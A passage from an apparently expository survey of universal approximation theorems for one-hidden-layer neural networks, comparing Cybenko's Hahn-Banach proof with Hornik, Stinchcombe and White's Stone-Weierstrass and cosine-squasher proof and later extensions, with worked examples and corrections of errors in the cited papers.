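The proof then approximates a continuous target h to within a tolerance ε. The other two conditions guarantee that for any two points x and y, some member of A equals h at both. For a fixed x, this gives one function for each y, and that function exceeds h − ε in a neighborhood of y. Because K is compact, finitely many of these neighborhoods cover it. The maximum of the corresponding functions exceeds h − ε everywhere and equals h at x, so it is below h + ε near x. The minimum of finitely many such maxima, for suitably chosen x, is within ε of h everywhere.

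### Why the theorem does not apply to sum networks directly

With a continuous, nonconstant activation function, sum networks separate points, vanish nowhere and are closed under sums. Whether they are closed under products depends on the activation function. Sutherland gives the exponential function as a case where they are:

exp(w·x) · exp(v·x) = exp((w + v)·x).

The product of two exponential units is another exponential unit, so the Stone-Weierstrass theorem applies immediately.

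The Stone-Weierstrass theorem does not apply immediately to sums of logistic units, because the product σ(x₁)σ(x₂) is not a finite sum of such units. One can prove this with a technique that Buhmann and Pinkus use for functions of this type in *Linear Combinations of Ridge Functions*. The derivative of a hidden unit σ(w·x + b) in a direction c is (c·w)σ′(w·x + b). This is zero if c is perpendicular to the weight vector w, and otherwise it still depends only on w·x.

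Suppose that σ(x₁)σ(x₂) were a sum of N logistic units on the unit square. Differentiate both sides N times, each time in a direction perpendicular to the weight vector of a different unit. Every unit on the right disappears at its turn and cannot come back, so the right side becomes zero. The left side becomes a weighted sum of the products

σ⁽ᵏ⁾(x₁) σ⁽ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁾(x₂), with k running from 0 to N,

where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative. The weights are not all zero, because they are the coefficients of a product of N nonzero linear expressions. For the logistic function, σ′ = σ − σ² and σ″ = σ − 3σ² + 2σ³, and in general σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is a polynomial of degree k + 1 in σ. Since the degrees are all different, the terms cannot cancel, and the left side is not zero.

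For instance, a single unit with w = (1, 1) is constant in the direction (1, −1). In that direction, the derivative of the product is

σ′(x₁)σ(x₂) − σ(x₁)σ′(x₂) = σ(x₁)σ(x₂)(σ(x₂) − σ(x₁)),

which is zero only where x₁ = x₂.

It would be enough for sum networks to approximate products closely. Theorem 2.4 implies that they can do this on a compact set, but they cannot do it on the whole plane. The product σ(x₁)σ(x₂) is a smoothed "and" of the kind described earlier, so every sum network differs from it by at least 1/4 somewhere on the plane. Any proof for one hidden layer therefore has to use the fact that K is bounded. Van Nuland proved that networks with two hidden layers, by contrast, can uniformly approximate products of networks on all of n-dimensional space.

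### Networks with products

Hornik and colleagues first allow products by considering sum-of-products networks,

G(x) = Σⱼ βⱼ Πₖ σ(wⱼₖ·x + bⱼₖ),

with finitely many hidden units in each product. To prove that these networks are dense for any continuous, nonconstant σ (Theorem 2.1), they check the three conditions.

The product of two sum-of-products networks is another such network, just as (2A + B) · 3C = 6AC + 3BC, so the networks form an algebra. To separate two points x and y, we pick numbers p and q with σ(p) ≠ σ(q), which exist because σ is not constant, and then pick w and b so that w·x + b = p and w·y + b = q. Redpath (2010), in *Universal Approximation properties of Feedforward Artificial Neural Networks*, does this using only one coordinate in which the points differ. For x = (0.2, 0.5), y = (0.6, 0.5), p = 0 and q = 2, the weights (5, 0) and the bias −1 work, and a logistic unit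 then equals 0.5 at x and 0.8808 at y. A unit with zero weights and a bias b for which σ(b) ≠ 0 is a nonzero constant, so the networks vanish nowhere.

This argument does not require σ to be a squashing function. Hornik and colleagues mention activation functions that rise like a squashing function up to some level and then fall back to zero. They use Theorem 2.1 with σ(t) = cos t to remove the products.

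### Turning products of cosines into sums

Adding the formulas

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b

and dividing by 2 gives

cos a cos b = ½[cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)].

The paper's appendix gives the identity as cos a cos b = cos(a + b) − cos(a − b), and Redpath's retelling repeats it. This is wrong, since at a = b = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The mistake does not affect the proof, which requires only that a product of two cosines be a weighted sum of two cosines.

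For hidden units, the identity becomes

cos(w·x + b) cos(v·x + c) = ½ cos((w + v)·x + b + c) + ½ cos((w − v)·x + b − c).

Both terms on the right are hidden units with cosine activation. For example, cos x₁ cos x₂ is half the sum of cos(x₁ + x₂) and cos(x₁ − x₂). Applying the identity repeatedly turns a product of l cosines into a sum of 2^(l−1) cosines, each with the same constant coefficient.

Every sum-of-products network with cosine activation is therefore also a sum network with cosine activation. By Theorem 2.1, for every continuous f on K and every tolerance, there is a finite sum

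T(x) = Σⱼ βⱼ cos(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

within that tolerance of f everywhere on K. This completes the use of the Stone-Weierstrass theorem. Each remaining step approximates a function of one variable.

### From the cosine to the cosine squasher

A cosine goes up and down forever, while a squashing function rises only once. The cosine squasher provides the link between them. It is the function

F(t) = 0 for t ≤ −π/2, (1 + sin t)/2 for −π/2 ≤ t ≤ π/2, and 1 for t ≥ π/2.

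It comes from Gallant and White's 1988 paper, *There Exists a Neural Network That Does Not Make Avoidable Mistakes*. The paper's network is designed to imitate Fourier series. Its connections from the inputs to the hidden layer are fixed, and it can approximate any square-integrable function.

Two copies of F produce one full wave. For every t from −π to π,

cos t = 2F(t + π/2) − 2F(t − π/2) − 1.

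Between −π and 0, the second copy is 0 and the first equals (1 + sin(t + π/2))/2 = (1 + cos t)/2, so the right side is 1 + cos t − 1 = cos t. Between 0 and π, the first copy is 1 and the second equals (1 − cos t)/2, so the right side is 2 − (1 − cos t) − 1 = cos t.

A longer interval needs one more copy of F for each additional half-wave, with output weights that alternate between 2 and −2. If L is an odd whole number, then on the interval from −Lπ to Lπ,

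cos t = −1 + 2 Σₖ (−1)ᵏ F(t + (L − k)π − π/2), with k running from 0 to 2L − 1.

For L = 3, six copies produce three full waves. Because K is bounded, the numbers wⱼ·x + bⱼ for x in K all lie in a bounded interval, so finitely many copies of F are enough to reproduce every cosine in T exactly.

### Building a squashing function from another one

Lemma A.2 in the paper completes the reduction. Let F be any continuous squashing function and σ any squashing function, continuous or not. For every ε > 0, there is a sum network H with one input and activation function σ such that |F(t) − H(t)| < ε for every real t.

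H is a staircase that follows F in small steps. Let ε < 1, and let Q be a whole number greater than 3/ε. For j = 1, …, Q − 1, let rⱼ be the last point at which F equals j/Q, and let r_Q be the last point at which F equals 1 − 1/(2Q). These points exist because F is continuous and takes every value between 0 and 1. We choose the last point because F may be constant on an interval.

Next choose M > 0 so large that σ(−M) < ε/(2Q) and σ(M) > 1 − ε/(2Q). For each j from 1 to Q − 1, let Aⱼ(t) be the function of the form λt + φ with

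Aⱼ(rⱼ) = −M and Aⱼ(rⱼ₊₁) = M.

The staircase is

H(t) = (1/Q)[σ(A₁(t)) + σ(A₂(t)) + … + σ(A_{Q−1}(t))].

Each unit is almost 0 up to rⱼ and almost 1 from rⱼ₊₁ onwards. In between it can rise smoothly, jump once or jump infinitely often. Its output weight is 1/Q, so it can change H by at most 1/Q however it rises, and σ therefore does not have to be continuous.

The paper prints the signs reversed, with M at the left end of each interval and −M at the right. Every unit would then fall from 1 to 0 as t increases, and H would be a descending staircase, close to 1 where F is close to 0. Redpath copies these signs and derives a formula for Aⱼ with a negative slope. Hornik and colleagues use the correct signs in their proof of Theorem 2.5, which builds similar staircases through given points.

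Suppose t lies between rⱼ and rⱼ₊₁. Then F(t) is between j/Q and (j + 1)/Q. The j − 1 units before the j-th are almost fully on, the later ones are almost fully off, and the j-th may be anywhere from 0 to 1. H(t) is therefore between (j − 1)/Q and j/Q, apart from a total deviation of less than ε/(2Q) from the units that are not quite on or off. The gap between F(t) and H(t) is at most 2/Q + ε/(2Q), which is below ε because 1/Q < ε/3. The gap is even smaller to the left of r₁ and to the right of r_Q. The paper requires only 1/Q < ε/2, which makes 2/Q less than ε, but with the deviation added the error can slightly exceed ε for some choices of σ, which a larger Q prevents.

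With the cosine squasher as F, a hard threshold as σ and Q = 4, F reaches 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 at about −0.524, 0, 0.524 and 0.848. The staircase H has three steps of height 1/4, halfway between neighbouring points, at −0.262, 0.262 and 0.686. Its largest error, about 0.38, is within the bound 2/Q = 0.5 and occurs just before the middle step, where F is 0.63 and H is still 0.25. The staircase stops at 3/4 while F rises to 1, but this gap is 1/Q, so it shrinks as Q grows.

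The lemma also gives Theorem 2.3, on sum-of-products networks with an arbitrary squashing function. If each factor in a product of l numbers between 0 and 1 changes by at most δ and stays in that range, the product changes by at most lδ. One can therefore replace each continuous squashing unit in a sum-of-products network with a sufficiently fine staircase. The proof for sum networks does not need Theorem 2.3.

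### Adding up the errors

Let f be a continuous function on the compact set K, let σ be any squashing function, and let ε > 0. The network is the result of the following choices, in this order:

1. Choose a sum of cosines T with |T(x) − f(x)| < ε/2 for every x in K. Let B be the sum of the absolute values of its output weights βⱼ. If B is zero, T is zero and a network with zero output weights is enough, so suppose B > 0.
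2. Choose an odd L such that wⱼ·x + bⱼ stays between −Lπ and Lπ for every x in K and every j. Replace each cosine with its 2L copies of the cosine squasher F and the constant −1. This step causes no error on K.
3. Replace every copy of F with a staircase H whose error is less than δ = ε/(8LB). Each cosine contains 2L copies of F with output weights of 2 or −2, so its error is less than 4Lδ. The error of the whole sum is less than 4LδB = ε/2.

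A unit with zero weights supplies the constants. The final network G is thus within ε of f everywhere on K.

G has only one hidden layer, even though it is built in several stages. The staircase applies σ to λt + φ, and the proof substitutes w·x + b for t, plus a constant shift that φ can absorb. The result is an ordinary hidden unit, as in Cybenko's proof. The remaining steps only add terms and multiply them by constants, so the linear output can do them all at once.

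Exponentials can also serve as the intermediate step, in place of cosines. Sutherland sketches a proof that approximates f by a sum of exponentials exp(w·x) and then each exponential by a sum of sigmoidal units. The staircase lemma makes this proof short. The exponential function only rises on an interval from −M to M, so a single continuous squashing function, stretched and shifted vertically, reproduces it there, whereas a cosine needs several.

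The sketch works if the units have biases, but Sutherland's statement of the result omits them and is false for logistic units without them. Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, the output G of a network without biases has the same sum G(x) + G(−x) for every x. If G were close to x² on [−1, 1], this sum would be close to 0 at x = 0 and to 2 at x = 1. Because the sum is constant, the maximum error is at least 1/2.

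The argument also applies to inputs that are not lists of numbers. Baghbanbashi and Ghorbanalizadeh replace w·x with a continuous linear functional of the input. The input can be a function, such as a temperature curve, and the functional could be the average temperature. They prove that sum networks with a continuous squashing function are dense on every compact set of such inputs, provided that the functionals separate points. Their proof combines the Hahn-Banach and Stone-Weierstrass theorems. Their introduction wrongly attributes a Hahn-Banach argument to both 1989 papers. The argument through cosines also works for these inputs, because the product formula does not depend on what is inside the cosines, and it covers discontinuous squashing functions as well.

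### From continuous to measurable functions

The second part of Theorem 2.4 concerns approximating a Borel measurable function g in measure, under a probability distribution μ on the inputs. The proof first approximates g in measure by a continuous function h, then approximates h in measure by a network. The triangle inequality then bounds the distance from the network to g.

Lemma A.1 provides the continuous function h. Hornik and colleagues first replace g with a bounded function by setting it to 0 wherever |g| exceeds some large number. Because g is finite at every point, the probability of the set where this changes g tends to 0 as that number grows. A standard theorem of measure theory then gives a continuous function whose average distance from the bounded function is as small as desired.

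To combine the two changes, they measure the gap by the average of min{|g(x) − h(x)|, 1}, which counts any gap above 1 as 1. If this capped average is η < 1, the gap exceeds √η with probability at most √η, so the distance in measure is at most √η. The square root is necessary because a gap of 0.3 on 30% of inputs, and no gap elsewhere, gives a capped average of 0.09 but a distance in measure of 0.3. Redpath infers that the distance in measure is below ε because the capped average is below ε. This does not follow, but making the capped average smaller than ε² repairs the proof.

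A function with an infinite discontinuity illustrates the steps. Let g(x) be 1/x for x > 0 and 0 for x ≤ 0, and let x follow the standard normal distribution. No continuous function is uniformly close to g near 0. Let h be 0 up to x = 0, rise in a straight line to 500 at x = 0.002, and equal 1/x from there on. Then h is continuous and differs from g only between 0 and 0.002, an interval with probability 0.0008. The interval [−4, 4] contains all but 0.00006 of the probability. By the first part of Theorem 2.4, some sum network is within 0.001 of h on that interval. The network therefore differs from g by more than 0.001 with probability less than 0.0009, so its distance in measure from g is at most 0.001.

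A shorter proof uses the theorems of Lusin and Tietze, as the proof of Corollary 2.1 does. These theorems give a continuous function that equals g on a compact set C of probability greater than 1 − ε/2, and some sum network is within ε/2 of that function on C. The network therefore differs from g by more than ε/2 only outside C, a region of probability less than ε/2.

For the L^p distances, closeness outside a small set is not enough, because a rare error can still be large enough to dominate the average. Baghbanbashi and Ghorbanalizadeh control the size of the errors by choosing the bound before the set. They first replace values of g above N with N and values below −N with −N, where N is large enough that the L^p distance changes by less than ε/2. Lusin's theorem then gives a compact set C on which the bounded function is continuous, and the Tietze theorem extends it from C without exceeding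 the bound N. Outside C the two functions differ by at most 2N, so it is enough that

(2N)ᵖ · (probability outside C) < (ε/2)ᵖ.

With N = 10, p = 1 and ε = 0.02, for example, the probability outside C has to be less than 0.0005.

This replaces g with a continuous function. A network that is uniformly close to that function on a compact set K is also close to it in L^p distance if K has probability 1. If some inputs could lie outside K, the network's errors there would count in full toward the L^p distance, and uniform closeness on K does not limit their size. That is why Corollary 2.2 requires a compact set of probability 1, while the result for distance in measure holds for every distribution.

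## How do the two proofs differ?

Cybenko argues by contradiction and works with measures, while Hornik and colleagues argue directly and work with approximating functions. Cybenko's proof requires only that sums and scalar multiples of networks are also networks. Hornik and colleagues use the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, which requires the same of products, so they first add products to the networks and then remove them.

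### Linear spaces and algebras

A linear space of continuous functions is dense exactly when it meets the Hahn-Banach criterion, which is that only the zero measure gives every function in the space an integral of zero. The Stone-Weierstrass conditions also guarantee density, but many dense spaces do not meet them. For example, the conditions require closure under products, which fails for sums of logistic units and for the continuous functions on [0, 1] whose graphs consist of finitely many straight segments, although both spaces are dense.

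Cybenko spends most of his proof showing that sigmoidal functions meet the criterion. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White check the Stone-Weierstrass conditions in a few lines and spend most of their proof getting from networks with products to networks without them. They start with the cosine because a product of cosines can be rewritten as a sum of cosines, which removes the products from the network.

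Cybenko's paper also uses the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, for sine, cosine and exponential activation functions. It divides the tools for proving density into those based on algebras and those based on translation-invariant spaces, which contain every shifted copy of their members. The main result of the second kind is Norbert Wiener's Tauberian theorem. It states that weighted sums G of shifted copies of given integrable functions can approximate every integrable function f, making ∫ |G(x) − f(x)| dx as small as desired, exactly when the Fourier transforms of the given functions have no common zero.

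Cybenko applies Wiener's theorem to an activation function of n variables that equals 1 inside a fixed rectangle and 0 outside it. Weighted sums of moved and rotated copies of this function, all the same size, can approximate every integrable function on n-dimensional space. The function's Fourier transform is zero at some frequencies, but rotating the rectangle moves these zeros, and no frequency is a zero for every rotation. A disc of fixed size in the plane does not work, because rotation leaves it unchanged and its Fourier transform is zero on certain circles. The Stone-Weierstrass theorem does not apply directly to the rectangle functions, because the product of two of them equals 1 only where their rectangles overlap, and the overlap usually has a different shape.

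### Sines and cosines in both proofs

Despite their different logic, both 1989 proofs go from hidden units to steps, from steps to waves, and from waves to all continuous functions:

| Stage | Proof by contradiction | Direct proof |
|---|---|---|
| From units to steps | Steep units tend to a step, so every half-space has zero charge | Steep units add up to a staircase |
| From steps to waves | Steps approximate the cosine and sine, so the measure has a zero Fourier transform | Staircases approximate the cosine squasher, whose copies add up to cosines |
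| From waves to continuous functions | Only the zero measure has a zero Fourier transform | Sums of cosines are dense |

The last row gives the same fact in two forms. With cosine as the activation function, the hidden units include cos(w·x) and, for b = −π/2, sin(w·x). The hidden units all integrate to zero against a measure exactly when the measure's Fourier transform is zero. By the Hahn-Banach criterion, sums of cosines are therefore dense exactly when only the zero measure has a zero Fourier transform. Cybenko remarked on this link, but elsewhere in his paper he treats the density of trigonometric polynomials as an application of the Stone-Weierstrass theorem.

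The difference in the first row is more substantial. Bounded convergence lets Cybenko ignore the points near the boundary where a steep unit still differs from the step. The direct proof has to bound the largest error, so it needs a staircase of many small steps.

A theorem of Stanisław Mazur, which follows from the Hahn-Banach theorem, connects the two approaches. If a sequence of continuous functions on a compact set stays within fixed bounds and converges at every point to a continuous limit, then some weighted averages of the functions converge to that limit uniformly. For example, let the k-th function on [0, 1] be a tent of height 1 between 1/(k + 1) and 1/k, and 0 elsewhere. These functions tend to 0 at every point, but not uniformly, because each one reaches height 1. Since the tents do not overlap, the average of the first 100 is never more than 0.01. Hornik and colleagues construct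 a similar average explicitly in their staircase, whereas the Hahn-Banach theorem guarantees that suitable averages exist without identifying them.

### Constructive and non-constructive proofs

A *constructive* proof gives a method for finding the object it proves to exist. Cybenko's proof is not constructive. It establishes density but does not show how to construct good approximations, which Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap (2026) list as a separate question in *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning*.

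Cybenko's theorem implies that a search for a network within ε of the target function f will succeed. Suppose that σ is the logistic function, and that we can compute f as accurately as we like and know how quickly it can change. We can then list all networks with rational weights and biases and compare each with f on a grid fine enough to bound the error between grid points. By the theorem, some network is within ε/2 of f. Small changes to its parameters hardly affect its output on the cube, so the list contains a network within ε of f. The search must therefore end, but the theorem gives no limit on how long it takes.

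Hornik and colleagues' proof for continuous functions is direct but not fully constructive. It relies on the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, whose proof uses compactness to select finitely many neighborhoods that cover K but does not specify which ones. This is the only abstract step, and every later choice is explicit for a known activation function such as the logistic.

The averages that Lipót Fejér introduced in 1900 make the first step explicit as well. The ordinary Fourier series of a continuous function can diverge at some points, but Fejér proved that the averages of its partial sums converge uniformly. For |x − 1/2| on [0, 1], the average of the first m partial sums is

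T(x) = 1/4 + (2/π²) Σₖ (1 − k/m) cos(2πkx)/k², with k running over the odd numbers below m.

With m = 10, the sum has five cosines and a constant, and its largest error is about 0.046, at the corner x = 1/2. With m = 100, it has fifty cosines and the error is about 0.007. If we replace each cosine with copies of the cosine squasher, and each copy with a staircase of logistic units, we get a network with a formula for every weight.

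For several inputs, we reflect f across the faces of the cube to obtain a periodic function on the whole space, and average in each coordinate. The result is a sum of products of cosines, which the product identity turns into a sum of cosines. This version of the proof uses Gallant and White's idea of reproducing Fourier series, but uniformly approximates every continuous function.

### Funahashi's integral formula

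Funahashi also built functions out of waves, and waves out of sigmoids, but started from the integral formula of Irie and Miyake. Let ψ be a function of one variable for which the area under |ψ| is finite. For every x and w,

∫ ψ(w·x + b) e^(−ib) db = c e^(iw·x), where c = ∫ ψ(t) e^(−it) dt.

Shifted copies of ψ thus add up to a wave. If f̂(w) = ∫ f(x) e^(−iw·x) dx is the Fourier transform of f, combining the waves gives

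f(x) = 1/((2π)ⁿc) · ∫∫ f̂(w) e^(−ib) ψ(w·x + b) db dw.

A sigmoid does not have a finite area under its graph, but the difference of two shifted copies does, so Funahashi took

ψ(t) = σ(t + α) − σ(t − α).

The formula also requires c to be nonzero. For the logistic function, c = 2π sin α / sinh π, which is about 0.458 for α = 1 but 0 for α = π. Funahashi proved that if c is zero, stretching or compressing ψ can make c nonzero.

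The rest of the proof turns the integral into a finite sum. Funahashi first smooths f slightly, which makes f̂ fall off rapidly, and then restricts w and b to a bounded region. On that region, a sum over a fine grid approximates the integral uniformly on K. Each grid point contributes one copy of ψ, which consists of two hidden units. The grid determines the weights and biases inside the units, and f̂ determines the output weights.

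Berzal calls both Cybenko's and Funahashi's proofs "non-constructive in the sense of parameter selection". This is true of Cybenko's, but Funahashi's gives a formula for every parameter, though the reader still has to work out how large and how fine the grid must be.

Funahashi gave a second proof for networks with two hidden layers, based on David Sprecher's refinement of Kolmogorov's theorem. He replaced both the inner and the outer functions in the exact formula with sums of sigmoids. This partly answers the objection that Kolmogorov's theorem requires special activation functions, because the network uses a fixed sigmoid, although it only approximates the target function instead of representing it exactly.

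### Constructions from the Radon transform

Carroll and Dickinson, in *Construction of Neural Nets Using the Radon Transform*, set out in 1989 to give a constructive proof of a result similar to Cybenko's. They used the inverse of the Radon transform, which recovers f from its integrals over flat surfaces in two stages. The first stage filters these integrals for each direction u, producing a function h(t, u) of the position t along that direction. The second, called back-projection, adds up the results over all directions:

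f(x) = ∫ h(u·x, u) du.

For a fixed u, h(u·x, u) varies only in the direction u, as a hidden unit does. Carroll and Dickinson replace the integral with a sum over finitely many directions. They then approximate each function of one variable by a step function, and each step by a steep sigmoid. The resulting network has one block of units per direction.

Any finite set of directions misses some functions completely, like the arrangements of charge that cancel on every half-plane whose direction is in the set. Carroll and Dickinson therefore increase the number of directions and bound the error for smooth functions. Their final theorem covers every square-integrable function that is zero outside a compact set, but uses mean-square distance instead of uniform distance.

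Their example is a continuous version of parity with three inputs. The target has a smooth peak at each corner of a cube, and the corner's parity determines the peak's sign. They use nine directions. Five contribute nothing because of the symmetry, and the other four have the same profile apart from its sign. Three sigmoids approximate the profile in each of these four directions, so the network has 12 hidden units. Its mean squared error is about 0.013, a tenth of the target's mean square of 0.13. With the exact profiles in place of the sigmoids, the error would still be 0.011, so most of it comes from using so few directions.

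In *Representation of Functions by Superpositions of a Step or Sigmoid Function*, Ito (1991) pointed out that the methods of Cybenko, Funahashi, Carroll and Dickinson, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White all work on compact sets and rescale the activation function. His own method, also based on the Radon transform, avoids both. He writes a smooth, rapidly decreasing function as an integral of step functions over all directions and positions, with an explicit formula for their heights. In one dimension, this means recovering f(x) by adding up its changes f′(t) dt from −∞ to x. A finite sum then approximates f uniformly on the whole space. For certain sigmoids, this works with weight vectors of length 1, so the units don't need to become steeper.

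Cybenko describes Lee Jones's constructive proof for bounded sigmoidal functions as simple. Ismailov (2026), in *Universal Approximation Theorem for Input-Connected Multilayer Perceptrons*, reports that Chen, Chen and Liu independently obtained a closely related result. The staircase method also extends to these functions because, when σ is bounded, a unit with a small output weight can add only a small error while it is between its two limits.

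### Later uses of Cybenko's method

Cybenko's argument adapts easily to other spaces and distances, because the Hahn-Banach theorem holds very generally and only the description of the functionals changes. *Neural Networks in Fréchet spaces* (2021) extends the argument to inputs from a Fréchet space, a type of complete vector space that can be infinite-dimensional. Many function spaces are Fréchet spaces. The paper's main result is that networks with a continuous, discriminatory activation function are dense on compact sets. Since it can be hard to check that a function is discriminatory in this setting, the paper also gives simpler sufficient conditions.

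*L^p Approximation Results for Infinite Dimensional Neural Networks* (Galimberti, 2026) proves a similar theorem for L^p distance on the whole space. The activation function σ maps the input space to itself, and a hidden unit has the form ℓ(σ(Ax + b)), where A is a continuous linear map, b is an element of the space, and ℓ is a continuous linear functional that turns the result into a number. As λ grows, σ(λx) must tend to one of three fixed elements, depending on whether x lies on one side of a certain hyperplane, on the other side, or on the hyperplane itself. One of the two side limits must not be a linear combination of the other two limits. The function σ must also be bounded and Borel measurable, but need not be continuous.

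Galimberti's proof follows Cybenko's closely, from the Hahn-Banach theorem to the Fourier transform, but one step is simpler. Cybenko varied the number φ to separate a half-space from its boundary, whereas Galimberti chooses ℓ to be 1 at one side limit and 0 at the other two elements, which removes the boundary from the equation. Galimberti notes that recent results on uniform approximation in weighted infinite-dimensional spaces use a version of the Stone-Weierstrass theorem instead.

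### Later uses of products

In *Universal approximation theorem for neural networks*, Ismailov (2024) applies the algebra method to inputs from a topological vector space, such as matrices, infinite sequences or functions. As in Baghbanbashi and Ghorbanalizadeh's networks, a continuous linear functional r(x) replaces w·x. Sums of the exponentials e^(r(x)) are dense on every compact set if the exponentials separate points. Networks with one input then approximate each exponential. The proof works for any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial.

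Although the paper's main theorem assumes a "Hahn-Banach extension property", its proof is not a version of Cybenko's. The property only ensures that there are enough continuous linear functionals to separate points. Some such assumption is necessary. In the space of functions on [0, 1] with finite ∫ √|f| and the distance ∫ √|f − g|, the only continuous linear functional is zero, so every hidden unit would be constant.

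In other architectures, the networks themselves can approximate products. Ismailov's 2026 paper studies deep networks in which every hidden unit receives the original input as well as the outputs of the previous layer. These extra connections make the set of functions the networks compute a linear space. Without them, x and σ(x) may each be the output of some network while their sum is not, because the two networks have different depths.

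To obtain products, Ismailov first approximates a square. If S is smooth and its second derivative at x₀ is not zero, then

[S(x₀ + δx) + S(x₀ − δx) − 2S(x₀)] / (δ²S″(x₀))

tends to x² as δ shrinks. With the logistic function, x₀ = 1 and δ = 0.1, for example, this gives 0.9989 at x = 1. If σ is not smooth, a smoothed version of it takes the place of S. Since the networks can be deep, they can also square the output of another network, and the identity

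uv = ½[(u + v)² − u² − v²]

gives the product of any two outputs u and v. The networks can therefore approximate every polynomial, and the Stone-Weierstrass theorem completes the proof. The result holds for every continuous activation function that is not of the form at + b. It even holds for σ(t) = t², with which a single hidden layer can produce only polynomials of degree at most 2.

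## What is the sigmoid needed for?

Both 1989 proofs use sigmoids to approximate step functions, which works because a sigmoid has different limits at −∞ and +∞. The S-shape and the exact limit values of 0 and 1 don't matter. Later theorems drop the condition on limits too, and ultimately require only that a continuous activation function not be a polynomial.

### Limits and monotonicity

Cybenko makes a hidden unit steeper until it becomes a step along the boundary Π of a half-space H. Suppose that σ is bounded and tends to p at minus infinity and to q at plus infinity, and let H′ be the other side of the boundary. If every hidden unit has integral zero against the signed measure μ, the steepening argument gives

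q μ(H) + σ(φ) μ(Π) + p μ(H′) = 0 for every φ.

If p and q differ, varying φ shows that μ(Π) is zero, as before. A unit with zero weights and a nonzero value shows that the total charge is zero, so μ(H′) = −μ(H). The equation then reduces to (q − p)μ(H) = 0, so μ(H) is zero. This generalisation, which Hornik calls trivial, covers tanh, for example, whose limits are −1 and 1.

The argument fails if the limits are equal. For the bell curve exp(−t²), which tends to 0 on both sides, the equation becomes exp(−φ²)μ(Π) = 0. This means only that no flat boundary carries any charge, which is true of every charge with a density. Sum networks of bell curves are still dense, as a later theorem shows, so only the method requires two different limits.

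Hornik and colleagues use the limits of σ in their staircase, where each unit must be almost off to the left of its step and almost on to the right. Monotonicity is convenient but not necessary. It guarantees that σ stays close to 1 once it gets there, and that a unit's value stays between 0 and 1 while it rises. Without monotonicity, σ still stays close to 1 beyond a large enough M, by the definition of a limit, and any bound on σ can replace the range from 0 to 1. For instance, the logistic curve with a bump added never exceeds 1.52, so a unit with output weight 1/Q adds at most 1.52/Q during its rise, which shrinks as Q grows.

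Sum-of-products networks need neither limits nor monotonicity, only a continuous, nonconstant σ. Sum networks have no products, so they need more from σ.

### Bounded activation functions

In 1991 Hornik replaced the requirement that σ have limits with the requirement that it be bounded and nonconstant. Under this condition, sum networks can approximate every function f with a finite average of |f|ᵖ as closely as desired in L^p distance. This holds for every finite p ≥ 1 and every probability distribution on the inputs, whereas the corresponding 1989 result required a compact set of probability 1. If σ is also continuous, sum networks are dense in the continuous functions on every compact set. The bell curve, the sine and sin(t)/t are all bounded, nonconstant and continuous.

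The printed statement of the first theorem has "unbounded" where the abstract has "bounded". The printed version is false because t² is unbounded and nonconstant, yet its sum networks are all polynomials of degree at most 2.

Berzal describes Hornik's results as building on the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, but the 1991 proof follows Cybenko's, whose Hahn-Banach argument works for both distances. The new part is a proof that every bounded, nonconstant σ is discriminatory:

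1. Suppose that a finite signed measure μ gives every hidden unit an integral of zero. Choose a direction u and project μ onto a line, as Cybenko does, to get a signed measure ν. Then ∫ σ(λt + b) dν(t) = 0 for every λ and b. Setting λ = 0 and choosing b so that σ(b) is not zero shows that the total charge of ν is zero.
2. Blur ν with the bell curve exp(−t²), which turns it into an integrable function h. Blurring averages shifted copies of ν, and a shift only changes the bias, so ∫ σ(λt + b)h(t) dt is also zero. A change of variable gives ∫ σ(t)h(at − c) dt = 0 for every c and every nonzero a.
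3. Suppose that h is not zero. Its Fourier transform is zero at frequency 0, because the total charge is zero. Stretching h moves any other zeros, so 0 is the only frequency at which the transforms of all the stretched copies vanish. By a refinement of Wiener's theorem, weighted sums of the functions h(at − c) can then approximate every integrable function f with ∫ f(t) dt = 0.
4. It follows that ∫ σ(t)f(t) dt = 0 for each such f. Let f be 1 on one interval, −1 on another of the same length, and 0 elsewhere. Then σ has the same average on both intervals. Since this holds for any two intervals of equal length, σ is constant, which contradicts the assumption.
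5. Therefore h = 0. The Fourier transform of the bell curve is never zero, so ν must be zero too. This is true in every direction, so the Fourier transform of μ is zero, and μ = 0.

Step 4 shows only that σ is constant except on a set of length zero, so the theorem must also exclude functions of this kind. For example, the function with σ(0) = 1 and σ(t) = 0 for every other t is bounded and not constant. With one input, however, a unit with a nonzero weight equals 0 except at a single point, and a unit with zero weight is constant. If the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, values at single points do not affect the L^p distance, so these networks approximate no better than constants do.

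The uniform version of the proof needs a continuous activation function because the hidden units have to belong to the space of continuous functions. Hornik described dropping this assumption altogether as an open and "quite challenging" problem. He concluded that the potential of neural networks comes from their architecture and not from the specific choice of activation function. But he also pointed out that polynomials fail, which limits this claim, and that the exponential function works although it is unbounded, so boundedness does not determine which functions work.

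### Why polynomials fail

In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed that, for a continuous σ, sum networks are dense in the continuous functions on every compact set if and only if σ is not a polynomial.

Networks with a polynomial σ cannot approximate every continuous function. If σ has degree k, then σ(w·x + b) is a polynomial of degree at most k in the inputs, and adding hidden units cannot raise the degree. With two inputs and k = 2, six coefficients (those of 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂²) describe the output of every network, even one with a million hidden units.

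With one input and σ(t) = t², the target x³ is out of reach. Define

L(f) = f(1) − 2f(1/2) + 2f(−1/2) − f(−1).

L is zero for 1, x and x², and therefore for every network, but L(x³) = 3/2. Since |L(f)| is at most 6 times the maximum of |f|, every network differs from x³ by at least 1/4 somewhere on [−1, 1]. For any degree k, a similar combination of values at k + 2 equally spaced points is zero for all polynomials of degree at most k but not for x^(k+1).

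### Why every other smooth function works

For the converse, suppose that σ has derivatives of every order and is not a polynomial, and start with one input. The expression

[σ(hx + b) − σ(b)]/h

is a sum network with two hidden units, one of which has zero weight. As h tends to 0, it tends to xσ′(b), uniformly on any bounded interval. The limit is the derivative of σ(wx + b) with respect to w, taken at w = 0.

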